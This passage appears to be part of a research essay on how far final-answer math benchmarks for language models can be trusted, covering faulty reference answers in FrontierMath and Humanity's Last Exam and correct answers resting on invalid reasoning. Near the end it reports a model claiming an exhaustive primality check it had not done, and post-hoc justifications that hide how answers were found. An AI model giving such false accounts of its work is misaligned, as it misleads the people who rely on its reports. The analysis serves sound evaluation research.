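Sometimes, though, comparing two answers requires solving the hardest part of the problem. One Omni-MATH problem asks for all pairs of positive integers (m, n) such that mn − 1 divides m² + n². There are infinitely many, and one way to generate them is to start a sequence with 1, 2 or 1, 3, make each new term five times the last minus the one before it, and take neighbouring terms in either order. Suppose the reference described the pairs this way and a response gave them as all positive integer solutions of m² + n² = 5(mn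 − 1). To confirm that the two descriptions match, a judge has to prove that every solution of the equation can be traced back to a starting pair. This descent is also the central argument of the problem, so a judge that can't find it has to guess whether the answers match.

A stronger model may find the proof, but no stronger model is available to judge the strongest one under test. Ballon and colleagues recommend using several judges on disputed answers when the judge isn't clearly more capable than the model being tested. A benchmark can also avoid the comparison by asking for the number of ordered pairs in which neither number exceeds 100. Any rule-based checker can verify the answer, 12, but a short computer search can find it without the descent argument.

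## Wrong and incomplete reference answers

The third premise is that the reference answer is correct and complete for the problem as presented to the model. Checkers and answer judges both compare the model's answer with the reference without verifying the reference itself. If the reference is wrong, making the checker more accurate only makes it reject the correct answer more reliably.

### Four kinds of fault

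One way to gauge a fault is by the score that a perfect solver, who always answers the printed question correctly, would get. On a sound problem, that score is 1. The first example below is real, and the others are invented.

| Fault | Problem | Stored reference | Correct response | Perfect solver's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | How often does speculative decoding accept a proposed token if both models are identical? | less than 1 | exactly 1 | 0 |
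| Incomplete solution set | Find all positive integers n for which n² − 19n + 99 is a perfect square | 9, 10 | 1, 9, 10, 18 | 0 |
| Statement does not fix the answer | In how many ways can six people sit at a round table? | 120 | 120, or 720 if the seats are numbered | 0 or 1 |
| No short answer | Prove that √2 is irrational | "√2 is irrational" | a proof | depends on the checker |

The first case comes from *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a revision of the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. Speculative decoding speeds up a language model by letting a draft model propose each token. The target model then accepts the token with probability min(1, P_target/P_draft), where P_target and P_draft are the probabilities the two models give it. If the models are identical, these probabilities are equal, so the acceptance rate is exactly 1. The original solution put the rate below 1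 because graphics chips round the two calculations slightly differently, but that difference comes from the hardware rather than the algorithm.

An incomplete solution set also gives the weaker solver the higher score, since a response that finds only 9 and 10 scores 1 and one that finds all four values scores 0. Omni-MATH-2 still has some references like this. If a problem asks for just one of several possible answers, a correct response scores 1 only if it happens to match the reference. Suppose the task is to name two primes that add up to 30 and the reference is 7 and 23. The pairs 11 and 19, and 13 and 17, are also correct, so a perfect solver who picks a pair at random scores 1 a third of the time.

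A misprint in a problem statement can also change the correct answer, so that it no longer matches the stored one. This happened with a public sample problem from Epoch AI's FrontierMath. Several models answered 281718171540, which was correct for the problem as printed, but received no credit. Epoch AI corrected the statement in January 2026, according to the changelog of its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

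Solvers can sometimes work around a misprint in a problem. In the discussion of *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, the person who wrote another public sample problem conceded that its statement had contained a nonsensical formula. They thought it too strong to call the whole problem nonsense, because they had heard that models had reached approximately correct answers anyway. On a problem like that, the score partly measures how well a model guesses what the writer meant.

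For the proof problem, the score does not measure the quality of the proof. A string checker would reject nearly every response, and a lenient answer judge might pass any response that repeats the claim.

### FrontierMath, from 1 in 20 to 42%

FrontierMath was reviewed more carefully than most benchmarks. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) describe in *FrontierMath* how more than 60 mathematicians helped develop it and expert reviewers checked each problem for correctness and ambiguity. In a second round, reviewers checked a random subsample and found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. The team compared this rate with ImageNet's, a collection of labelled images, and offered bounties for finding further errors.

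Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) put the original estimate slightly higher, at 7%. This covered fatal ambiguities in the problem statements as well as faults in the answer key or checking script. By October 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems, but it assumed 10% to be conservative.

More faults turned up as models improved. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reported faults in two problems, found during an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 models. Tier 4 is the hardest part of the benchmark and had 48 private problems at the time. One fault was in the grading program, so Epoch AI re-graded the saved answers, and five model configurations gained a point. The other was in the problem statement. Epoch AI corrected it and gave the problem again to every model that had scored over 10% on Tier 4, and two of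 them solved it. GPT-5.2 Pro gained credit for both problems, worth 4.2 percentage points.

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review before releasing new scores. Version 2 followed on 12 June.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | All |
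|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% | 42% |

A third of 350 is about 117, so the finished review dealt with about 30 more problems than the May notice suggested. Epoch AI fixed nearly all the faulty problems in Tiers 1–3 but dropped 7 of the 19 in Tier 4. The changelog does not separate corrections to problem statements from corrections to answers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". Many FrontierMath answers are large integers, and one mistake anywhere in the derivation of such an answer is enough to make the reference answer wrong.

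The gap between 5% and 42% suggests that the early reviewers missed most of the errors. If the problems in the second review had the same error rate as the later collection, those reviewers caught about one error in eight, though this estimate is rough because the collection grew after the review. Solving one of these problems can take an expert hours or days, and a reviewer who follows the author's solution instead of solving the problem independently can easily accept its mistakes.

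Every model scored higher under version 2, and Epoch AI describes the new ranking as similar to the old. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led at launch, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Given these scores, probably no more than about 13% of the references in version 2 are wrong, if the model worked independently of whoever wrote them. This is because a correct answer can't match a wrong reference, and two separate derivations are unlikely to reach the same wrong large integer.

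### The ceiling on a perfect model

Let e be the share of problems with a faulty statement or reference, and m the chance that a perfect solver's answer matches the stored one anyway. The highest score that a perfect solver can expect is

1 − e(1 − m)

With 42% of the reference answers faulty (e = 0.42) and perfect solvers matching none of them (m = 0), the accuracy ceiling is 58%. If perfect solvers matched a fifth of the faulty answers, perhaps by guessing the intended question, the ceiling would be 66%.

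The next table shows how faulty reference answers affect the scores of imperfect models, assuming that faulty problems are as hard as sound ones and that no correct answer matches a faulty reference.

| True accuracy | Score with 5% faulty | Score with 42% faulty | Share of recorded failures that are correct answers (42% faulty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.9% | 1.7% | 1% |
| 30% | 28.5% | 17.4% | 15% |
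| 60% | 57.0% | 34.8% | 39% |
| 87% | 82.7% | 50.5% | 74% |
| 100% | 95.0% | 58.0% | 100% |

A wrong reference answer doesn't lower a model's score on a problem it can't solve. When FrontierMath appeared, no model solved more than 2% of it, so even a very bad answer key would have lowered scores by only a point or two. For a model as good as Fable 5, the same key would have marked correct answers wrong on more than a third of the problems.

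This changes the interpretation of Epoch AI's October 2025 analysis. Epoch AI had pooled all its runs of every model and found that 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, or 57%, had been solved at least once. It estimated that with further runs this share would level off below 70%. After allowing for errors in 10% of the problems, it concluded that about 20% were probably too hard for the models of the time. As a check, it drew ten problems that no model had solved and ran GPT-5 on each another 100 times, but GPT-5 solved none of them.

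More attempts can't help when the reference answer is wrong. At the rate found in version 2, about 124 of those 290 problems would have been faulty, and 125 were unsolved. These may not be the same problems, since models may have matched some faulty references and some sound problems were surely too hard. Still, errors in the answer key may explain a large part of the apparent difficulty.

In 2025, Edward Vendrow and colleagues at MIT released GSM8K-Platinum, a cleaned version of the 1,319 test problems in the grade-school math benchmark GSM8K. They ran several leading models on the test and reread the 219 problems on which at least one model's answer differed from the reference answer. They removed 110 of these, mostly for ambiguous or contradictory wording, corrected the answers to 10, and left 99 unchanged.

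On the original test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking and Llama 405B made 45 errors each. On the cleaned test, Claude made 2 and Llama 17. The old scores made two different models look equally good because most of the recorded errors fell on faulty problems. The value of m in the ceiling formula must also be much higher here, since Claude made only 45 errors in total and so must have matched the stored answer on at least 75 of the 120 faulty problems. A reader can often guess what a badly worded question was meant to ask, but has no way to guess a wrong twelve-digit integer.

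### Answers or statements

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many subjects, has the breakdown that is missing for FrontierMath. Zhai and colleagues had outside experts judge each question's statement, answer and worked solution separately. Several leading models also attempted each question eight times. In-house experts weighed all the evidence and passed 668 questions unchanged. For questions that seemed repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections and the in-house experts settled on a final version, producing 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remain in the dataset, labeled "uncertain".

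In mathematics, the answers were the main problem. Among the mathematics questions that did not pass the first stage, more than 92% had valid statements, but 36.8% had invalid answers. In the revised mathematics questions, 89.4% of the faults in answers were errors rather than incompleteness, vagueness or bad formatting. GSM8K-Platinum, by contrast, found far more bad statements than bad answers. This may be because elementary problems involve easy arithmetic but are written in everyday language, which is easy to get wrong, while a research-level question can be precise and still be too hard for its author to answer correctly.

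Many of the 1,143 revisions changed only the worked solution, which is not used in scoring, so the total overstates the effect on scores. Zhai and colleagues therefore reported separate results for questions with a revised statement or answer. They used only questions without images and averaged five runs.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
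|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The revision broke a tie but otherwise left the ranking unchanged. The gaps between scores changed more, with Gemini's lead over GPT-5.2 shrinking from 7.1 points to 4.9. On the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first.

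The table also gives an estimate of the share of questions that changed. If scores on the unchanged questions stay the same, this share equals the gain on all questions divided by the gain on the changed ones. For GPT-5.2 it is 9.95/38.04, or 26%, and it is the same for four of the other six models.

Once corrected, these questions look easier than the rest. Grok 4.1 solves 43% of them but, by the same arithmetic, only about 24% of the unchanged ones. HLE's organisers had admitted only questions that leading models of the time got wrong, and an easy question with a wrong answer key passes that filter. The review may also contribute to the gap, because experts who look for errors with the help of models will mostly find them in questions that models can solve.

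### When models agree against the reference

Reviewers don't have time to solve every problem from scratch, so they first check problems where strong models agree with one another but disagree with the reference. This works because a problem usually has one correct answer and many wrong ones, so two models that fail will seldom give the same wrong answer.

A reviewer can look for wrong references by checking problems where two models give the same answer and it contradicts the key. Suppose 50 of 1,000 problems have wrong references, and two models each solve 60% of problems, independently of each other. Both will be right on 18 of the 50, so those 18 will be flagged. If the models also make the same mistake on 1% of the 950 sound problems, that adds about 10 false alarms. The reviewer then reads 28 problems instead of 1,000 and finds 18 of the faulty ones, but misses the other 32. Models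 that solve 90% of problems would flag about 40 of the 50, while models that solve 2% would probably flag none. That may be why nobody found the scale of FrontierMath's errors this way in 2024.

A model's stated confidence gives another signal. On the HLE questions that were changed, Zhai and colleagues found a large mismatch between how confident models were and how often the benchmark marked them right. For GPT-5.2, their measure of this mismatch fell from 63 to 28 after the corrections, so much of the apparent overconfidence had come from bad questions and answer keys.

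A wrong reference answer is hard to detect when models make the same mistake as the problem's author. If they all learned a false formula from the same textbook, the models' answers match the reference and nobody rechecks the problem. Vendrow and colleagues did not review 1,100 GSM8K problems because no model had disagreed with the reference answers. Checking a random sample of such problems would show how often the models and the reference are wrong together.

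Adding models helps less than it might seem, because their abilities overlap. In Epoch AI's pooled runs, 140 of the 165 solved problems were solved in at least two of six groups of runs, and 32 runs of GPT-5 produced only one solution that no other run had found. The main exception was ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web and solved 14 problems that nothing else did. This overlap makes it risky to treat the answers of five models as independent evidence, though it doesn't prove that their mistakes overlap too.

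The danger is worse when the models under test also help to rewrite the answer key. In the example above, suppose the reviewers are tired and adopt the models' shared answer in all 28 cases. Ten correct references are then replaced with wrong ones. The two models each gain a point, and a third model that had solved those ten problems loses one, so the gap shifts by two points in favor of the first two. Every later model will also be graded against their mistakes on those ten problems.

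Reviewers should still consider corrections that come from a model. If a model's answer to a physics calculation is marked wrong but its working points to a sign error in the human solution, a physicist can check that error line by line, regardless of who noticed it first. Selection bias remains a risk, because if reviewers recheck only the answers marked wrong, corrections can raise the tested model's score but never lower it. On a 50-problem test, each correction in the model's favor would add two percentage points.

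It is safest to have an expert solve the disputed problem without seeing either answer, which could take days per problem for FrontierMath. Zhai and colleagues left the final decision to experts and used model output as supporting evidence. They work at Alibaba, whose Qwen3-Max-Thinking is one of the models in their table. Its gain of 8.2 points is near the low end of the range, so there is no sign that the revision favoured it.

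FrontierMath is harder for outsiders to check. Epoch AI's May notice does not name the models that did the flagging, and only twelve problems are public. OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems at the core of the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that nobody else may see them or their answers without OpenAI's written permission. OpenAI has the solutions to all but 50, which are held back for independent tests. Other developers have to trust that Epoch AI's reviewers got the 135 corrections right.

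## What a correct answer implies about the reasoning

The fourth premise is that a correct final answer shows valid reasoning. This premise is less reliable the more often the model gets the right answer without a valid argument.

### The chance that a correct answer rests on a valid argument

Take one model and one problem. Let v be the chance that a response contains valid reasoning, and g the chance that a response without it still gives the correct answer. A valid argument always ends in the correct answer, so a share v of all responses are both valid and correct. Another share, (1 − v)g, are correct but not valid. Dividing the valid responses by all the correct ones gives

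P(valid given correct) = v / (v + (1 − v)g)

| v | g | Score, v + (1 − v)g | P(valid given correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.001 | 30.1% | 99.8% |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 51.0% | 59% |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 33.5% | 15% |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 93.0% | 97% |

A model with v = 0.30 and g = 0.001 scores about the same as one with v = 0.05 and g = 0.30. Yet nearly all of the first model's correct answers rest on valid arguments, compared with about one in seven of the second's. The score can't distinguish the two models because it combines v and g into a single number.

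A correct answer is weaker evidence of valid reasoning on a hard problem, because difficulty lowers v while an answer such as 3 or 1/2 can remain just as easy to guess. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, found more shortcuts on harder problems. For a model that usually reasons validly, even a large g weakens the evidence only slightly, as the last row shows. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) likewise reports that the gap between correct answers and correct reasoning shrinks for the best models.

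Stronger models also seem to guess better. Ren and colleagues assessed eleven models' answers and methods on hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. If we count as valid every correct solution that their automatic judge did not flag as a shortcut, their figures imply a g of about 0.05 for GPT-4.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.7. These estimates are rough, because the judge missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts found and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions.

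### A thousand possible answers

A response without a valid argument has usually calculated something related to the problem and rarely picks its answer at random. The chance that a blind guess on the AIME is right, 0.001, is therefore a poor estimate of g, and using it would make almost every correct answer look like good evidence of valid reasoning.

One problem from the 2025 AIME starts with x₁ = 25/11 and defines each later term by

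xₖ₊₁ = (xₖ + 1/xₖ − 1)/3

*Challenging the Boundaries of Reasoning* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's o3-mini solved a problem about a sequence whose 2025th term, x₂₀₂₅, is m/n in lowest terms. The task was to find the remainder when m + n is divided by 1000. The model computed m + n for the first three terms and got 36, 432 and 62,208, which are 36 × 12⁰, 36 × 12¹ and 36 × 12³. From these it inferred that the sum for xₖ is 36 × 12^(2ᵏ⁻¹ − 1). Its solution included a statement that induction would prove this formula, but no proof, and went on to the correct answer, 248.

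The formula is true, and the proof takes a few lines. If xₖ = m/n in lowest terms, then xₖ₊₁ = (m² − mn + n²)/(3mn). When 3 divides m + n, only a factor of 3 cancels, so the new numerator and denominator add up to (m + n)²/3, which is again divisible by 3. Starting from a sum of 36, this rule produces o3-mini's formula.

The value of g is the average success rate of the methods that invalid responses use, weighted by how often they use each one. Suppose 40% of the invalid responses to a problem extrapolate from small cases and are right 70% of the time, while the other 60% guess blindly. Then g = 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.001, or about 0.28, even though the contest allows a thousand possible answers.

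### Other routes to a correct answer

A model may reach the correct answer without sound reasoning when there are only a few natural candidates. In a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a snail named Turbo must cross a board with 2024 rows and 2023 columns. Every row except the first and last hides one monster, no column holds more than one, and meeting a monster sends Turbo back to the start. Contestants must find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees a crossing, which is 3. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* describes ten runs of that Google model on the problem. Four gave the answer 3 with completely incorrect reasoning. They sent Turbo down two adjacent columns and argued that some third attempt must succeed, without describing one, but no third attempt is certain to work after those two. Another four answered 2022.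 The model may also have memorized the correct answer, since the problem was public before its training ended.

A numerical search can find an answer without explaining it. In an example from Ren and colleagues, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit integer. It took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality and multiplied runs of primes until one product matched. They class this as a shortcut because it bypasses the number theory that the problem was meant to test. The argument is still valid, since a number has only one factorisation into primes. A search fails to establish the answer when other candidates remain possible, as when a program samples a function at many points and reports the largest value found.

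Errors can also cancel. One response to a 2026 AIME problem dropped a −1 and counted over the wrong range, but still got the correct answer, 70.

Finally, a model may have memorized the answer. Ren and colleagues describe a physics problem on the shape of a hanging elastic rope with no natural length. The model got stuck, wrote that it recalled the shape as a parabola, added "I've seen this", and then gave a two-line justification.

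### An easy guess and a difficult bound

Symmetry often suggests where an expression is largest or smallest. Suppose a problem asks for the maximum of

S = a³b + b³c + c³a

over all real numbers with a² + b² + c² = 3. The obvious choice is a = b = c = 1, which gives S = 3. This is indeed the maximum, so a response that boxes 3 at this point receives full credit. But it has shown only that S can reach 3, not that S can't exceed it.

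The upper bound is much harder to prove. *Problem 12*, a page on the competition site Art of Problem Solving, gives this identity:

(a² + b² + c²)² − 3S = ½[(a² − 2ab + bc − c² + ca)² + (b² − 2bc + ca − a² + ab)² + (c² − 2ca + ab − b² + bc)²]

1. Expanding both sides confirms that they are equal.
2. The right side is half a sum of squares, so it is never negative. Therefore 3S ≤ (a² + b² + c²)².
3. Since a² + b² + c² = 3, this says that 3S ≤ 9, so S ≤ 3.

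Checking the identity takes only patient algebra, but finding it is difficult. One obstacle is that S also equals 3 when a, b and c are in the ratio sin²(4π/7) : sin²(2π/7) : sin²(π/7), or roughly a = 1.437, b = 0.924 and c = 0.285. A proof can't use an estimate that is exact only when a = b = c, because it would give a bound above 3 at this other point.

The same point defeats the symmetric guess in a problem from OlymMATH, the olympiad-level benchmark that Sun and colleagues built. The task is to minimise

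(a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴)⁴ + 1000(a²b² + b²c² + c²a²)

given that S = 3. Setting a = b = c = 1 gives 3⁴ + 3000 = 3081, which was o3-mini's answer. At the unequal point, the fourth powers add up to 5 and the products to 2, so the value is 5⁴ + 2000 = 2625.

This is the true minimum. Write p for the sum of fourth powers and q for the sum of products. Then p + 2q = (a² + b² + c²)² ≥ 3S = 9, so the expression is at least p⁴ + 500(9 − p). That lower bound is smallest at p = 5, where it equals 2625.

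A response that simply assumes symmetry has the same gap in both problems. It scores 1 on the maximum and 0 on the minimum.

### More attempts, more lucky matches

Some evaluations give a model several attempts at a problem and count it as solved if any final answer is correct. Suppose the model never reasons validly about a problem, but each attempt independently has probability g of giving the correct answer anyway. The chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts is then 1 − (1 − g)ᵏ.

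| g | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 0.05 | 5.0% | 18.5% | 56.0% | 96.2% |
| 0.30 | 30.0% | 76.0% | 99.7% | nearly 100% |

Sun and colleagues tested a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on the 100 hard problems in OlymMATH. It answered 1.5% correctly on a single attempt and 30% at least once in 64 attempts. Its most common answer was wrong on every problem. Sun and colleagues interpret such gains from repeated attempts as evidence that a model can produce correct solutions but needs several attempts to do so. Luck could produce the same pattern. If each attempt at each problem had a 0.56% chance of matching the correct answer by luck, the model would be expected to match about 30% of the answers at least once in 64 attempts. That rate is less than half the 1.5% observed. The scores alone can't show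 which explanation is right.

Averaging the attempts, as MathArena does, avoids this inflation but leaves g unchanged. Taking the most common answer helps only when invalid responses give different answers. If 30% of the invalid responses reach the correct answer by extrapolating the same pattern and the rest scatter over many wrong answers, the correct answer will still be the most common.

### Four different faults

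Calling all of these responses "guesses" hides differences that matter to a grader.

A false step is a claim that is untrue or doesn't follow from what came before. In o3-mini's response to the OlymMATH minimum problem, one false step is the inequality a²b² + b²c² + c²a² ≥ 3, since the sum is 2 at the unequal point. Responses with correct answers also contain false steps, such as the identity with the missing −1.

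A justification is missing when a solution makes a true claim without giving the reason it needs. In an example from Sun and colleagues, o3-mini maximised the area of a triangle whose sides satisfy 2a² + b² + c² = 4. It assumed that b = c and got the right answer, √5/5. A short argument justifies the assumption. For a fixed a, b² + c² is also fixed, so the vertex opposite side a stays at a constant distance from that side's midpoint. The triangle is therefore tallest when the vertex is directly above the midpoint, where b = c. Gaps differ greatly in size, however, and the missing proof that S ≤ 3 is almost the whole problem.

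A correct heuristic argument gives good reason to believe the answer without proving it. For example, a response might test S at a million random points and never find a value above 3. Such an argument can be free of false claims if it is presented as evidence instead of a proof. Turning it into a proof takes a new idea, such as the sum of squares. A grader might accept the heuristic argument in an exploratory calculation but reject it in a proof contest.

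The written explanation may also fail to reflect how the model found its answer. In the rope problem, the model recalled the parabola and justified it afterwards. This fault is separate from the other three because a justification added afterwards can be valid. The tension in such a rope is proportional to its stretch, so a proof that it hangs in a parabola needs only a few lines, and someone who reads only the finished solution would find nothing wrong. The model's intermediate reasoning, if available, can reveal the mismatch, and sometimes a claimed calculation can be shown to be made up. Ren and colleagues report a response that claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime, although the number equals 23² × 1867.

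Calculating P(valid given correct) requires a definition of "valid". A response is invalid as a proof if an essential part of its argument contains a false step or a large gap, or if the response relies on heuristic evidence. An unfaithful explanation can still be a valid proof, but it undermines claims about how the model thinks.

### Designing answers that are hard to guess

Problem writers can try to lower g. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a collection of research-level questions, requires each answer to be "unguessable", meaning roughly that a reader allowed several guesses but no detailed work should have no realistic chance of getting it right. Its guidelines also rule out questions that are difficult only because of computation. OlymMATH combines several answers into one. For example, it asks for the sum of the squares of all possible edge lengths of a cube rather than for one possible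 length, so a response that finds only one case will usually be wrong.

Epoch AI designed FrontierMath's problems to be guessproof. It says the problems should have large answers and should also resist extrapolation from small cases. A large answer doesn't by itself prevent such extrapolation. In the AIME recurrence, m + n for the 2025th term is far too long to write out, yet a formula guessed from three terms gives it exactly.

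The design only partly worked. For *Beyond benchmark scores*, Ho, Denain and Glazer (2025) asked fourteen mathematicians to read 29 of o3-mini's full reasoning traces on FrontierMath. They found that a substantial minority of the correct responses involved "cheesing", their word for reaching an answer without all the intended reasoning. In one, the model computed the answer from a correct conjecture that it did not try to prove. Elliot Glazer, FrontierMath's lead mathematician, had earlier made a stronger statement about Tier 3, then the hardest level. Second Thoughts' *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* quotes him as saying that most of the solutions there came from "heuristic shortcuts rather than genuine mathematical understanding".

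A problem may not require the intended work even if its answer is hard to guess. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem after apparently finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about. Using a published theorem is legitimate, so v may be high here, but the result is weaker evidence of the model's ability to invent an argument.

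Another option is to ask for something that is hard to find but easy to verify. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a separate set of unsolved problems whose solutions a program can check. When the task is to construct one object with certain properties, even a lucky guess is a full solution if it passes a complete check. But passing a finite number of tests doesn't prove that a method works in every case, if that is what the task requires.

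### Whether guessing well is mathematics

Critics object that short-answer problems reward different skills from proofs, even when the answers are hard to guess. *People aren't properly calibrated on FrontierMath* argues that coming up with an answer is easy compared with coming up with a solution. According to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, contests like the AIME mainly test knowledge of an advanced school curriculum and careful calculation, while the USAMO and IMO also require rigorous proof. The harder USAMO and IMO problems also require abstraction, creativity and long chains of steps.

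Access to code can make a correct answer weaker evidence of mathematical reasoning. One 2025 AIME problem is to count the triples of positive integers up to 3⁶ whose cubes add up to a multiple of 3⁷. Epoch AI notes that this is easy with a Python script but much harder by hand. A model that writes a program to search exhaustively can get the right answer, but this tests almost none of the number theory needed to solve the problem by hand.

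Finding the answer isn't always easy, though. For the last problem of the 2025 IMO, the naive guess is 4048, but the true minimum is much smaller. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) infers that no language model found the right value that summer, and adds that proving it optimal is a separate challenge.

Defenders of short answers can reply that guessing well is a mathematical ability. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt says that working through examples and noticing unexpected properties is "a big part of how math moves forward". One of the mathematicians who read o3-mini's traces called the model a "vibes-based inductive reasoner" and credited it with a mathematician-like curiosity about experiments that take little effort.

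*Conjecturing* (2025) tested models' ability to find an answer separately from their ability to prove it. It asked them to conjecture the answer to a problem and state it in formal language, without a proof. GPT-4.1 gave the right conjecture for 15 of 457 problems on its first attempt. In many of the failures, it wrote a definition or lemma instead of a conjecture, so the low figure partly reflects the unusual format.

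A final-answer score can be used to compare how well models find answers, or to predict how often they will be right on similar problems. If a model answers 51% of such problems correctly, a user who needs only final answers can expect about half of them to be right, whether the model proved or guessed them. The prediction becomes unreliable on problems where the obvious pattern fails, as it did on the problem o3-mini answered with 3081.

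Correct final answers don't show that a model can prove its results, or that its written solutions are safe to use as examples of good reasoning, whether for students or as training data. If 5% of a model's solutions are valid and 30% of the invalid ones still reach the correct answer, then 85% of the solutions with correct answers have invalid arguments.

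## What experts find when they read solutions with correct answers

Since 2022, several teams have measured how often correct answers rest on invalid arguments. They set aside the responses with wrong answers and have people or language models check the reasoning in the rest. The share of flawed arguments they report ranges from about 3% to over 90%.

### Grade-school problems in 2022

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared ten systems built on the same 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model. For each system, raters read solutions to 200 GSM8K problems that it had answered correctly, with two raters labelling each solution. They looked for the first major mistake, meaning a step that states something incorrect or that the model would have to undo to reach a correct solution.

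By this standard, between 3.4% and 19.8% of the solutions with correct answers had a reasoning error, depending on the system. The raters often disagreed. For the system at 19.8%, at least one rater objected to 31.7% of the solutions, but both objected to only 7.9%, and the published rate is the average of those two figures. For the system at 3.4%, the two raters never objected to the same solution.

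In one problem, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the task is to find how many masks he uses every two days. The model correctly works out that he uses 6 masks a day. It then multiplies 6 by 2 to get the correct answer, 12, but justifies this step with the nonsensical statement that "there are 2 days in a day".

Two of the systems had almost the same final-answer score but different rates of reasoning errors. The one trained on human-written solutions got 22.3% of final answers wrong and had a reasoning error rate of 11.4%. The other, trained on its own solutions that reached the right answer, got 23.5% of final answers wrong and had a reasoning error rate of 19.8%. The size of the gap in reasoning error rates is uncertain because the raters disagreed.

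Uesato and colleagues also generated 96 solutions and used a second model to help choose among them. This cut the first system's reasoning error rate from 11.4% to 4.4%, even though the second model had learned only from whether final answers were right. They warned that the result might not hold in other subjects, because wrong steps seldom lead to the right answer in problems like these.

### Contest problems

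On harder problems, choosing among many attempts helped much less. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, tested three general-purpose Llama models and three Qwen models specialised in mathematics. The problems were 100 from MATH, 90 from the AIME and 100 from Omni-MATH. Human readers rejected a solution with a correct answer if it had any of four faults:

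- a jump in reasoning, where an essential step or calculation is missing
- a logical error, such as a misapplied theorem or an unjustified assumption
- a calculation error, even if another error cancels it
- a conceptual error, such as misreading the problem

Although the readers could ignore minor errors that didn't affect the answer, they still found flawed solutions across models and levels of difficulty. Using a scoring model to select from more attempts did not significantly reduce the share of flawed solutions. The measure these flaws inflated most was the share of problems with at least one correct answer in N attempts.

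In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two open models trained with rewards for correct answers, to 146 olympiad-style problems. The problems came from OpenMathReasoning (a training collection from Nvidia), the IMO and a preliminary round of the Chinese olympiad. Mathematics graduate students with contest experience read the solutions and labelled a solution sound only if every step followed from the problem and the steps before it. Each label went through three rounds of review by different readers.

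| Source | Problems | Correct answers | Correct answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese preliminary round | 59 | 52 | 28 (53.8%) |
| IMO | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| OpenMathReasoning | 56 | 52 | 30 (57.7%) |
| All | 146 | 117 | 58 (49.6%) |

The models answered 80.1% of the problems correctly but solved only 39.7% with sound reasoning. The counts show that among OpenMathReasoning solutions with correct answers, 57.7% had sound reasoning and 42.3% had flaws. The paper's introduction mistakenly gives 57.7% as the share with flaws.

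The IMO result comes from only 13 solutions. Even if a fifth of such solutions were sound, a sample of 13 would contain no sound ones about one time in eighteen. Guo and colleagues classed 59.8% of the flawed solutions in their dataset as logical fallacies and 34.1% as guesses, including patterns spotted in examples but never proved. Calculation errors, circular arguments and mishandled inequalities made up the rest.

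### Inequalities with short answers

The highest rates come from inequalities, where the answer is often much easier to find than the proof. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu et al., 2025) introduced IneqMath, whose 200 test problems come from IMO-level medallists. Each problem requires either finding the best constant in an inequality or choosing the relation between two expressions from six options.

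One of IneqMath's training problems shows how little work the second kind can require. For positive a, b and c with abc = 1, the task is to compare

(b + c)/√a + (c + a)/√b + (a + b)/√c  with  √a + √b + √c + 3

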